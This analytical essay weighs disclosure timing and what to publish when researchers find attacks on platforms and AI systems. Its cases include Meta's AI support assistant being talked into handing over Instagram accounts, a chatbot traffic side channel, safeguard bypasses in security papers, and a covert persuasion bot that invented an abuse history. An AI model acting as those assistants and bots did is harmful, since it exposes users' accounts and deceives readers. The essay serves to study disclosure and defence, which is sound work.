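A crude limit on requests would have interfered with ordinary use, because WhatsApp regularly checks people's address books. The company instead began estimating how many different accounts each user looks up over time, and restricted those who look up suspiciously many. It also limited how many public pictures and descriptions one user can retrieve. Early publication would have pressed WhatsApp to choose a quicker fix, perhaps one that also restricted honest users.

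WhatsApp's vice president of engineering, Nitin Gupta, thanked the researchers for their "responsible partnership" in a statement that the University of Vienna published. Gupta said the company had found no evidence that malicious people had used the method. This is only weakly reassuring, because the researchers had sent their requests from one university server for months without disguising themselves, and nobody from Meta contacted them about it. A later search of the company's records might have been more thorough, but Gupta didn't describe one.

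WhatsApp assigned no CVE, a public identifier for a software flaw, because it doesn't issue them for flaws on its own servers. Without the paper, users might never have learned that the weakness had existed.

### Fake trends on Twitter

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) reported an attack that others were already using. Since 2015, attackers had used bots and hijacked accounts to push topics onto Twitter's trends list, and the evidence of their coordination disappeared quickly. The researchers detected more than 19,000 fake trends and 108,000 participating accounts. The attacks produced at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten global trends.

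The researchers notified Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020, each time with a detailed description and the accounts involved. Twitter acknowledged the attacks after the first notice and promised to forward the second to the relevant team. The researchers followed up but saw no sign of progress. The attacks were still going on in February 2021, about 19 months after the first notice and more than six times the length of a 90-day disclosure deadline.

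Keeping quiet would have done less good here than in the WhatsApp case, because the attackers already knew the method, while journalists, researchers and ordinary readers still took the trends for public opinion. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, notes that one fake trend, a slogan telling Syrians to get out, had distorted at least five studies of social media, in which researchers attributed it to genuine users.

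However, Twitter didn't fix the weakness in its trends system after publication. Elmas found that the attacks were still running in 2023 and identified about 212,000 bots that had taken part over the years. Twitter had repeatedly removed or locked thousands of them, but the attackers soon replaced them with other accounts.

Two cases aren't enough to explain why Meta responded to the threat of publication while Twitter didn't respond even after publication. Meta may have had more to fear, since Ireland's data protection regulator had investigated an earlier scraping of Facebook. A fake trend probably did Twitter little harm. Twitter charged companies to promote their brands in the trends list, which gave it a reason to keep the list credible, but evidently that wasn't enough to make it respond.

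### A worm released in protest

In 2019 a group of Russian app developers called Bagosi attacked the social network VKontakte to punish it for ignoring a bug report. According to Naked Security's *Virus attack! Hackers unleash social media worm after bug report ignored*, the group said it had reported the bug a year earlier. VKontakte had neither acknowledged the report nor paid for it, although it had run a bug bounty since 2015.

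On 14 February the group released a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Anyone who viewed its post unwittingly shared a link to it on the groups and pages they managed. Bagosi estimated that it affected about 140,000 people. VKontakte said it began deleting the posts within a minute and fixed the flaw within 20. It banned the group's account but restored it after finding that the worm had stolen no data.

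The speed of the repair supports Bagosi's complaint. Engineers could fix the flaw in 20 minutes, but it had apparently survived for a year because nobody dealt with the report. However, the worm demonstrated the flaw by making thousands of people spread spam. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who kept a major internet flaw secret for months while companies repaired it, told Naked Security that harmless proofs of concept don't usually manipulate live systems. He didn't call the worm malicious, but thought that researchers who wanted to protect users could be "friendlier".

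Kaminsky's criticism seems right, and perhaps too gentle. A self-spreading program can do damage that its makers didn't expect, and they may not be able to stop it once it starts spreading. Bagosi could have used test accounts to show a journalist the flaw, named a publication date and then warned users. That would have embarrassed VKontakte without making its users part of the demonstration.

### Telling many companies at once

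If several platforms share a weakness, the researcher has to decide how long to wait for the slowest. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) faced this problem with AI chatbots. In *Whisper Leak*, they showed that someone watching a user's encrypted connection could often guess the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the data. They work at Microsoft, whose security response centre helped them notify the providers.

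They say they notified 28 providers in June 2025. They had tested 28 models from only 11 providers, so they either warned many companies whose models they hadn't tested or counted models as providers. By November they could name four companies that had introduced defences.

| Provider | Defence in place |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 |

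Other providers declined to fix the problem, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or held the paper until November to give willing companies time to act. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired in September, before Microsoft had protected its own customers. Waiting for every provider would have let a company that never answered delay the warning for everyone.

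The companies that declined may not all have been careless. The attack exploits the fact that chatbots send their answers piece by piece, which users like because they can start reading immediately. None of the three defences the researchers tested stopped the attack completely, and each slows responses or uses more bandwidth. In a test of one Microsoft-hosted model, random padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how rarely it raises false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or thought this probably made the attack impractical for now, but said better methods could change that.

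A researcher who finds a weakness common to several social platforms could follow much the same plan. The researcher should send the report to all the platforms on the same day, with one publication date and evidence specific to each. The date should give a company that is working on the problem a realistic chance to finish, and it shouldn't change because another company hasn't replied. A researcher who plans to publish which platforms responded should say so in the first message, since a company may care more about being the only one named as unprotected than about the flaw.

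### Attacks that also rely on an AI model

Suppose a researcher shows that an AI model will write hundreds of believable posts for fake accounts, and that a platform fails to catch them. The platform can remove the accounts, but only the model's developer can change what the model will write, so both need a report. The developer's bug bounty may not accept one. Meta, for example, is interested in privacy and security problems with its language models, such as ways to extract their training data, and writing propaganda on request doesn't obviously qualify.

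*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would follow rules of conduct and report flaws on a standard form. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it might affect, because an attack that works on one model may work on others.

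The standard form seems easiest to adopt, since companies wouldn't have to agree on anything else. A wide scope would help with manipulation in particular, because companies could no longer reject a report just for describing misuse instead of a bug. The shared channel is harder to adopt because it would hold a collection of unfixed weaknesses that attackers would want to read, and someone would have to decide which companies to trust with each report.

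It would also increase the number of reports without adding people to handle them. According to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic's Glasswing programme found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Of the subset checked, 90.6% were genuine, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Reports about model behaviour would probably be harder to check than reports of software flaws, since the same request can get a different answer each time.

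On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse where open-source developers and operators of critical infrastructure can confirm findings, avoid duplicate work and decide which patches to distribute first. According to *Policy Pulse*, it runs alongside the existing disclosure channels. It seems designed for flaws in code, so a researcher whose attack uses a model to write for fake accounts would still have to contact the model's developer and the platform separately.

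### When the platform doesn't answer

A researcher who hears nothing back should keep a dated record of every message, which makes it easier to show later that they gave the platform a fair chance to respond.

1. **Resend the report.** After a week or two, the researcher should write again with the most serious consequence in the title, and ask for a named contact. It is safer to add to the existing report than to open a new one. In its Hacker Plus rules, Meta counts a participant's own duplicates against their score, and the Vienna team's second report disappeared into their first. If the bounty team says that the matter is out of scope, the platform's trust-and-safety investigators are the next people to try.

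2. **Ask a coordinator to help.** CISA and its counterparts in other countries can contact a company on the researcher's behalf and manage a case that involves several companies. Since 17 September 2026, CISA has taken reports through a new system called VINCE-NT, as Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, explains. CISA's coordinators deal with flaws in software and hardware, so they are a natural choice for something like WhatsApp's missing limits. The Vienna team's timeline mentions no coordinator, and one might have saved them months. A report about fake accounts is less likely to fit.

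3. **Consider a regulator.** A data protection authority is the obvious choice if the attack exposes personal data. In the EU, the regulators who enforce the Digital Services Act may be interested in manipulation on a very large platform. A regulator can demand answers that a researcher can't, but it may also investigate for years or fine the company, and the researcher loses some control over the timing. The report should therefore go to the platform first unless users are in immediate danger.

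4. **Set a publication date.** Meta asks researchers to allow "reasonable time" before they disclose anything, but doesn't say how long that is. The researcher should name a day on the calendar, preferably in the first report, and say what would justify moving it. The Vienna team's offer of more time in return for real work on a fix is a good model. A promise to forward the report shouldn't be enough. Meta made one almost a year before it engaged, and Twitter made one in 2020 but the attacks were still running in 2023.

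5. **Warn the people affected.** If the date passes without a fix, users need to know what could happen to them and what they can do about it. For WhatsApp, that would have meant advice to hide profile pictures and descriptions from strangers. Readers of a manipulated trends list can't change a setting, but they can stop treating a trend as evidence of what the public thinks. Journalists and researchers who rely on the list should hear about it too.

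## Whether publication helps attackers or protects the public

A publication date puts pressure on a platform, but publication also lets attackers read the findings. How much that matters depends on what attackers do with the findings and whether anyone else can use them for protection. Nearly all the data on attackers come from software flaws, and most of the data on the public come from misinformation experiments, so applying either to social platforms takes some guesswork.

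### How attackers respond to a published flaw

Companies miss many attacks and don't report all of those they notice, so it is hard to tell whether attacks rise after publication. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) avoided this problem by using honeypots, computers connected to the internet only to attract attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate visitors, so attacks on it are easy to recognise. The researchers collected data from 14 honeypots over nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched the traffic with known signs of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws.

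They then compared attacks on published flaws with attacks on secret ones, which nobody had yet published or patched. Between periods, attacks per computer per day seemed to rise by 0.74 more for published flaws than for secret ones. When they used a regression to control for fixed differences between the flaws, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11.

The 0.74 figure appears to result from a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation enters this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the average effect to about 0.25, which is less than the standard error of 0.33 given for the original figure. The regression estimate doesn't depend on this calculation, but it is the difference between two imprecise numbers. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The study makes it plausible that publication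 leads to somewhat more attacks, but provides very little evidence of how many more.

The results on timing are more useful. In a model that followed flaws over time, attacks jumped after publication and then declined. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch and 16 days after one became public with a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that patches show attackers what to exploit, much as Project Zero argues today.

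Secrecy didn't prevent attacks either. In about a quarter of the cases where the honeypots recorded attacks on a flaw, the flaw was still secret. But honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and attackers in 2003 lacked today's tools and markets for stolen accounts.

A researcher can announce a flaw without publishing an exploit for it. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. The median time to an exploit's publication was two days, but a few very late exploits raised the mean to 91. The 4% figure suggests that if the discoverer withholds a working exploit, often nobody else publishes one. But many of the flaws without public exploits may not have been worth exploiting, and the figures can't include exploits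 that attackers kept to themselves.

Releasing an exploit before a patch exists seems to lead to earlier attacks. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) examined 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited, and compared attackers' progress with that of organisations repairing their systems. Attackers were ahead for about nine of the 15 months studied, but for 12 months when the exploit code came out before the patch. According to the report, early release led to exploitation 47 days sooner.

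Some of those 47 days may reflect which flaws people choose to write exploits for. A flaw that gives control of many machines interests both researchers and criminals, so attacks might have come early anyway. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, so it can't show whether published code ever drew many attackers to a flaw they had been ignoring. Kenna Security, which commissioned the work, sold software for deciding which flaws to repair first, so it had an interest in showing that timing matters.

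Other attack records suggest that full disclosure makes attacks start sooner and reach more targets than limited disclosure does, while the total volume of attacks stays about the same. If publishing the code mainly changes the timing of attacks, withholding it for 47 days could prevent the attack entirely when the platform finishes a repair in that time, but would only postpone the attack when no repair is coming.

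### Why manipulation is harder to defend against

Arora and colleagues also give a simple model of an attacker's profit, which helps explain why the evidence from software may not carry over:

profit = ρkn(1 − θ) − (C₀ + ck)

Here k is the number of attacks, n is the share of users whose systems have the flaw, and θ (theta) is the share of those users who are protected. The attacker gains ρ (rho) from each success, pays C₀ to develop or obtain the exploit, and pays c for each attack. Publication can lower C₀ and make more attackers aware of the opportunity. It can also raise θ, because people learn that they need protection. Whether attacks rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

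If the flaw is in a platform's own servers, a repair protects every user at once and the attack stops working. If the attack works by persuading people, publication may do little to protect users, so it would mostly help attackers.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make a similar argument without the equation. They note that AI researchers on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and a student who rebuilt GPT-2 objected that software embargoes often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the conditions that make disclosure work for software also hold for AI.

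Conditions favour publishing software flaws. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can spread automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication. AI misuse more often exploits an ordinary social habit. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is so useful that nobody would want to give it up.

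They also give an example from outside AI. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete fix was to replace the building's master-key system, which was very expensive. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing unfixed flaws was fairly normal in computer security. Ranking systems are more like those locks than like Windows, but a platform can at least replace its own ranking everywhere at once.

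Publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls into this zone depends on what is published. A new insight helps experts who had almost reached it, finished code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained model weights help people who can't afford the training. A government agency might therefore learn nothing from a published bot that a lone spammer could use immediately.

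Defenders may also learn little from publication. Facebook employs many AI researchers, and Shevlane and Dafoe think such a company is often more likely than anyone else to discover a problem independently. But a company can know about a weakness and not fix it, as the earlier papers on WhatsApp suggest. Publication then helps mainly by putting pressure on the company, a benefit their paper hardly discusses.

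Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Their advice seems right when a field can agree on a rule, since otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. It is less convincing when the other likely publisher is a criminal on Telegram, who will not follow the rule. They do consider, in their framework, the chance that attackers will find the method themselves or learn it from each other.

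Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They offer no measurements and deliberately leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress. One of their main worries was that detectors of machine-written text would fail. Grover's developers had found that after its detector filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. The worry was reasonable, but it matters less now that platforms such as Meta can find influence networks by how accounts behave.

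### The four kinds of platform weakness

The argument from software fits some platform attacks well and others badly.

| Weakness | What publication gives attackers | What it lets defenders do |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A method that works until the repair | Repair it for everyone, often within days |
| Ranking or trends | A lot if the method is new, little if people already sell it | Start a slow redesign; tell readers to distrust the ranking |
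| Poor enforcement | Proof that the checks can fail, and perhaps how | Remove known accounts and tighten the checks |
| Openness to persuasion | The idea, which is often most of the method | Remove covert accounts and warn readers, with uncertain results |

Publishing a software flaw before the platform repairs it helps attackers, but may also speed up the repair. After the repair, attackers can no longer use the flaw on that platform, and engineers elsewhere can learn from the mistake.

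The case for publishing an attack on a ranking system depends more on whether attackers already use the method, as they did to fake Turkish trends on Twitter. If the researchers had invented that method, there would have been no fake trends to warn the public about, and attackers could have used the published method for years because Twitter was slow to respond.

Publishing how often fake accounts get past a platform's checks shows would-be attackers that the checks can be beaten, but people who sell fake accounts already know that. It also gives advertisers, regulators and users information they can't easily get themselves. Publishing how the accounts got through, however, mostly helps people trying to evade the same checks.

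Another demonstration that AI can change minds gives attackers little, because the idea is already well known. Comparisons between persuasion techniques, including negative results, could help them more. Profiling users barely helped the Zurich team's AI, so an attacker could decide to skip it, saving money and avoiding the risk of being caught collecting the data. A platform would also find this result useful, but couldn't use it to repair anything.

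### Meta's AI support assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support, including help with passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Attackers discovered that they could use the support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* that Meta said the assistant had worked properly and blamed separate code that should have checked whether a request came from the account's owner.

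The attackers had kept the method among themselves for about two months. A Telegram channel first posted about the flaw at the end of March, according to *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (Koebler, 2026), which the news site 404 Media published on 1 June. In a legal filing in Maine, Meta dated the start of the abuse to about 17 April, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May. Word of the method began to spread through several Telegram channels the same day (Krebs on Security, 2026).

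Meta counted 20,225 accounts taken over between 17 April and 31 May. If the pace was steady, attackers took about 460 accounts a day, and a report that reached Meta a week earlier would have spared about 3,200 people. The real pace was probably uneven. Meta hasn't released daily figures, so outsiders can't tell whether takeovers surged when the instructions began to spread.

The attackers' costs (C₀ in the profit model) were close to zero because the method needed no special software. Some short usernames sell for a great deal, and the hackers claimed that the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars together. Under these conditions, even a few days of wide publicity could do serious damage, and so could months of quiet use by people who knew where to sell the accounts.

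The press reports came at about the time of the repair. On 1 June, Koebler heard from Telegram channels that the method had stopped working within the previous day, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had fixed the issue. On 2 June, more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of one Telegram channel claimed they could still exploit the assistant. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reports both claims but cautions that attackers may not have used the same technique on all these accounts. Sellers kept offering stolen names after the announced repair, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), though they might have stolen those names weeks before.

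There is no good evidence that the news reports caused more takeovers. The wider circulation of the instructions on Telegram may even have ended the abuse, since Meta discovered the problem the day they spread. Meta then switched off the tool, cancelled existing password-reset links and made affected users pass an extra security check. It also promised to examine similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

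Users could have protected themselves much earlier with a warning. The hackers said that their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* adds that attackers could still request a password reset for such an account but couldn't take it over. Without mentioning the assistant, a public warning in April could have said that criminals were abusing account recovery and told people to turn on this protection. It would have helped careful users most, and many others would probably have ignored it.

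404 Media's article went further and quoted a request that an attacker had typed to the assistant. The wording was already circulating on Telegram and the flaw seemed to have been fixed, so the quotation may have done no harm. But it added little for ordinary readers, and a day later people were doubting the fix.

### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Researchers often justify publication by saying it raises awareness. They may mean that users will take more care, that platforms will come under pressure, or that lawmakers will act, and the evidence differs for each. Instagram users had a setting they could switch on, but people reading a faked trend or arguing with a hidden bot have to rely on their judgement, so it matters whether teaching can improve it.

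Psychologists have tested whether showing people common manipulation techniques before they meet them offers protection, a method called inoculation. For *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies, and tested them in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people. Viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

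The team then ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube, in a field study of 22,632 people. When asked about a manipulative statement within a day of seeing a video, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than people who hadn't seen one. The gain is small for each person but could be worthwhile across millions of viewers, because the advertisements are cheap. However, the question itself prompted people to look for manipulation, and people who encounter a hidden bot on a forum would get no such prompt.

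In a test of inoculation, general suspicion can also look like skill at spotting false stories. Suppose that people believe 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones before a lesson, and 60% and 30% afterwards. They now reject more false stories, but they are no better at telling the two apart, because the gap is still 30 percentage points. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and found roughly this pattern. People who played games about misinformation became more likely to call any story false.

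Later evidence is more favourable. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon et al., 2025) combined 33 experiments and found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Some of the researchers had helped develop the inoculation method, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques probably helps a little, at least for a while and on tests like these.

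Warning people about AI accounts may not protect them from AI persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. About 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, some of them labeled as AI-written. The messages shifted people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

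This counts against the hope that exposing hidden bots will make readers resistant to them. A reader who learns that a commenter is a machine still doesn't know whether its argument is sound, and it may well be. Readers might react more strongly to learning that a bot invented a history of abuse, as one of the Zurich accounts did, because they would then know that the testimony was false. The labeling experiment didn't test for that reaction.

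### Warnings that also lower trust in true information

Some AI researchers proposed simply warning society that machine-written text was coming. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that constant vigilance is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information as well. They had no data on this, but later experiments have provided some.

*Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones. Of the three, the news coverage is closest to what happens when reporters write about a paper on a platform attack.

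This side effect matters more when less of what people read is false. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 posts are true and 50 are false, and a warning lowers belief in both kinds by ten percentage points. A reader then rejects five more false posts and 95 more true ones. The warning may still be worthwhile, because a single false belief can do more damage than several missed truths. But an experiment that shows people equal numbers of true and false items, as many do, will make the warning look more beneficial than it would be on a platform where most posts are true.

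Alarm can have political effects too. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) found that sweeping warnings about disinformation made Americans think the danger was greater, left them less satisfied with democracy and increased their support for restrictive rules on online speech. Some of that reaction might be justified if a warning is accurate, but not if it exaggerates the danger.

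Dishonest politicians can also exploit public doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. People read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Calling the story misinformation won back some support, more than staying silent or apologising did. The tactic worked when the scandal was reported in writing, but mostly failed when it was shown on video.

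These experiments didn't vary whether people had recently heard about deepfakes or bots, so they don't show that publishing an attack makes the lie more effective. The video results also predate much of the recent progress in video generation, and viewers may now find such a denial easier to believe. On social platforms, the closest equivalent is a politician who dismisses a real protest as the work of bots, and who could cite newly published research showing that bots can fake one.

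Precise findings probably carry less of this risk than sweeping ones, though none of these experiments tested research papers directly. If the Zurich draft had mentioned Reddit's bans, for example, readers would have learned both that hidden bots exist and that a platform can find many of them.

### Pressure on platforms and lawmakers

There is better evidence that publicity makes companies act than that it makes users more careful. Software vendors and WhatsApp seem to have responded to publication or the threat of it, though Twitter did not fix its trends system. Publicity seems to work best when engineers can make a definite fix and the company would be embarrassed not to. No one has shown that it makes companies redesign a ranking system that earns them money.

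Lawmakers and regulators sometimes act too, but publication's contribution is much harder to judge. In April 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry after press reports that a collection of scraped Facebook data was available online, and in November 2022 it fined Meta €265 million. The reports clearly prompted the inquiry, but they described data that was already exposed, which is more alarming than a researcher's demonstration. The regulator also had a law it could apply, and there may be no such law against a misleading trends list.

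In the support-assistant case, the public learned how many users the hackers had reached through a notice filed under an existing law. Stone would not give TechCrunch the number, but later that week Meta gave it to Maine's attorney general in a data breach notice, and Whittaker reported it the next day. Breach laws cover stolen personal data, so nobody would have to file a similar notice about how many people had argued with a covert bot or read a fake trend, and a researcher's paper may be the only public source for those numbers.

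## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

When a paper demonstrates an attack on a platform, it makes more sense to decide whether to publish each part than to judge the paper as a whole, because the parts are useful to different people. Regulators can use the attack's success rate to help judge how serious the problem is, and publishing it does little for spammers. Working code would help spammers a great deal and regulators hardly at all. For example, a researcher can publish how many people argued with a covert bot without publishing the bot.

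A good test for deciding what to publish is whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This test comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a plan for measuring how easily people can get AI models to break their safety rules. Under the plan, a public report may give overall results, system versions, broad categories of attack and sanitized examples. Whether to release more depends on how much damage the weakness could do, whether it also affects other systems, how far attackers could scale it up, and whether anyone can patch it.

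The last column of this table is only a rough summary, because few fields have written rules for every part.

| Part of the work | Who gains from it | Who could misuse it | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the weakness | Users, journalists, regulators and other platforms | Attackers skilled enough to work out the rest | Publish after a fix or a deadline |
| Success rates | Regulators, and platforms deciding what to repair first | Attackers choosing between methods | Publish overall figures |
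| General mechanism | Engineers on other platforms, other researchers | Attackers who can build their own tools | Publish in outline |
| Exact settings and prompts | The platform's engineers, researchers repeating the work | People with little skill | Mixed, often with no stated reason |
| Code | The same engineers and researchers | People who couldn't write it themselves | Mixed; security researchers often publish it, privacy researchers often don't |
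| Trained models | Researchers building detectors | People who can't afford the training | Withhold or restrict access, with exceptions such as GPT-4chan |
| Account lists | The platform's investigators, researchers who study bots | Operators checking which accounts researchers have found; people who harass anyone on the list, including users listed by mistake | Give to the platform, sometimes publish |
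| Personal data | Almost nobody outside the research team | Stalkers, fraudsters and employers | Delete, or keep private |
| Detection signals | Other platforms and researchers | Operators who want to evade detection | Companies stay vague, academics publish |

A researcher can often remove the dangerous detail from one of these parts and publish the rest. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether AI models give away hazardous biomedical information, publicly describes all 24 of its scenarios and includes prompt templates with placeholders for the sensitive names, quantities and procedures. Readers can see how the researchers built a prompt without getting one that works. A paper on hidden bots could similarly show how the bots' instructions were organised and leave out the wording that got past a model's refusals.

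Security researchers often don't explain how they decided what to publish and what to withhold. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers presenting AI agents that break into computer systems. In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, while 91% described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. In nine papers, the researchers deliberately got around an AI model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer how.

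Researchers published their code in 39% of the papers. In another 11%, they withheld the full code but printed the prompts that drove the attack. They explicitly withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons in 7%, and didn't mention its availability in the remaining 43%. Printing the prompts may be riskier than releasing the code, because with a capable agent the prompts can be most of the attack. Not mentioning availability is also a problem, because readers can't tell whether the researchers chose to withhold the code or never considered the question. However, some researchers may have taken precautions they didn't report, and those who study attacks on social platforms may have different habits.

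### A calculation with invented numbers

The marginal risk of a publication is the harm that it adds to what attackers could do without it. A researcher can make a rough estimate of this for each part of the work:

added harm = groups helped × months saved × harm per month × share not blocked

Here the number of groups counts the attackers who would use the part, and the number of months is how much sooner it would let them start. The harm per month is what one group would do if nobody stopped it, and the last factor is the share of that harm the platform's defences would miss.

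The numbers here are invented. Suppose a researcher finds a weakness that lets them push any phrase into a platform's trends list. Other people already exploit it to do 100 units of harm a month. Publishing the attack code would save 20 more groups two months of work each. Each group would try to do 10 units of harm a month, and the platform would block half of it. The code would also help the platform fix the weakness half a month sooner, which would prevent 50 units of harm.

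Publishing only the success rates would save the same groups about three days, because they would know the attack is worth building. The publicity would bring the fix forward by a month and so prevent 100 units of harm.

| Part | Calculation | Added harm | Benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 × 2 × 10 × 0.5 | 200 | 50 | Withhold |
| Success rates | 20 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 | 10 | 100 | Publish |
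| Code, if an AI model can rebuild it in days | 20 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 | 10 | 50 | Publish |

With these numbers, publishing the code does more harm than good only if attackers would need more than about two weeks to write it themselves. If they can get an AI model to rebuild it in about three days, publishing is the better choice, because the published version saves them very little time. The time they need is probably falling. For example, Anthropic found its Mythos Preview model far more capable than earlier ones at exploiting flaws in part of the Firefox browser, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

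But this reversal assumes that the published code would still bring the platform's fix forward by half a month, which is questionable. If an AI model can rebuild the code for attackers in three days, it can do the same for the platform's engineers. If the published code saved the engineers only three days too, the benefit would fall to 10 and the calculation would end in a tie.

The engineers may not need the code to be public, since the researcher can send it to them privately. The platform would then get its 50 units of benefit without the 200 units of harm. Public release would need another justification, such as pressuring a platform that has ignored the private report.

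The formula multiplies four guesses, so their errors multiply too. If each guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the added harm from the code could be anywhere from 12.5 to 3,200. Halving two of the guesses would make the harm equal to the benefit. The decision to publish the success rates is less sensitive to these errors, because it would change only if all four guesses were half their true values.

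The calculation leaves out who suffers the harm and who gets the benefit. It also assumes that harm is steady, although twenty groups might do almost nothing for years before one of them fakes a trend on the eve of an election. Finally, it leaves out the value of being able to change one's mind. Researchers can publish withheld code later but can't take it back once thousands of people have copied it, which is a good reason to wait when the estimated harm and benefit are close.

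The attack's mechanism, settings and results for each variant might look harmless separately, yet together let a reader write the code in an afternoon. Researchers should therefore weigh the benefits and risks of publishing all the material together, as well as each part. They should withhold personal data regardless of the benefits, because users who never agreed to take part still have a claim to privacy, even if publishing their messages would speed up a fix.

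### Whether attackers could do it anyway

Researchers who publish an attack often argue that withholding it would barely delay attackers, who could do it anyway. Li (2026) relied on this argument in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* to publish a way of identifying people who had given interviews to Anthropic. Although the interviews weren't on a social platform, the same kind of attack can identify people who post on one under a pseudonym.

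In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists and had AI agents search the web for the research they described. Twenty-four of the interviews seemed to discuss at least one publication, and Li matched six of them to specific works. Some of these works were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Exposure could hurt scientists who had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules.

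Li contacted Anthropic one day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down, at least temporarily, and asking for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had already agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified this in the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026, so Li had no fix to wait for.

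Li judged that publishing would add limited risk because anyone could use the same AI tools and the attack needed no advanced skill. Motivated attackers might already have found it. A public account would let others measure the problem and develop defences. Li still withheld the code, the detailed prompts, the participants' names and the steps for getting around the models' safeguards.

Withholding the prompts can protect people even if attackers could easily do without them, because some potential attackers wouldn't bother to make the effort. Someone determined to expose a scientist would work out the prompts, while someone merely curious about a colleague might try a ready-made tool but not spend an evening building one. Li's choice makes sense if there are many more curious people than determined ones, which seems likely but is hard to measure.

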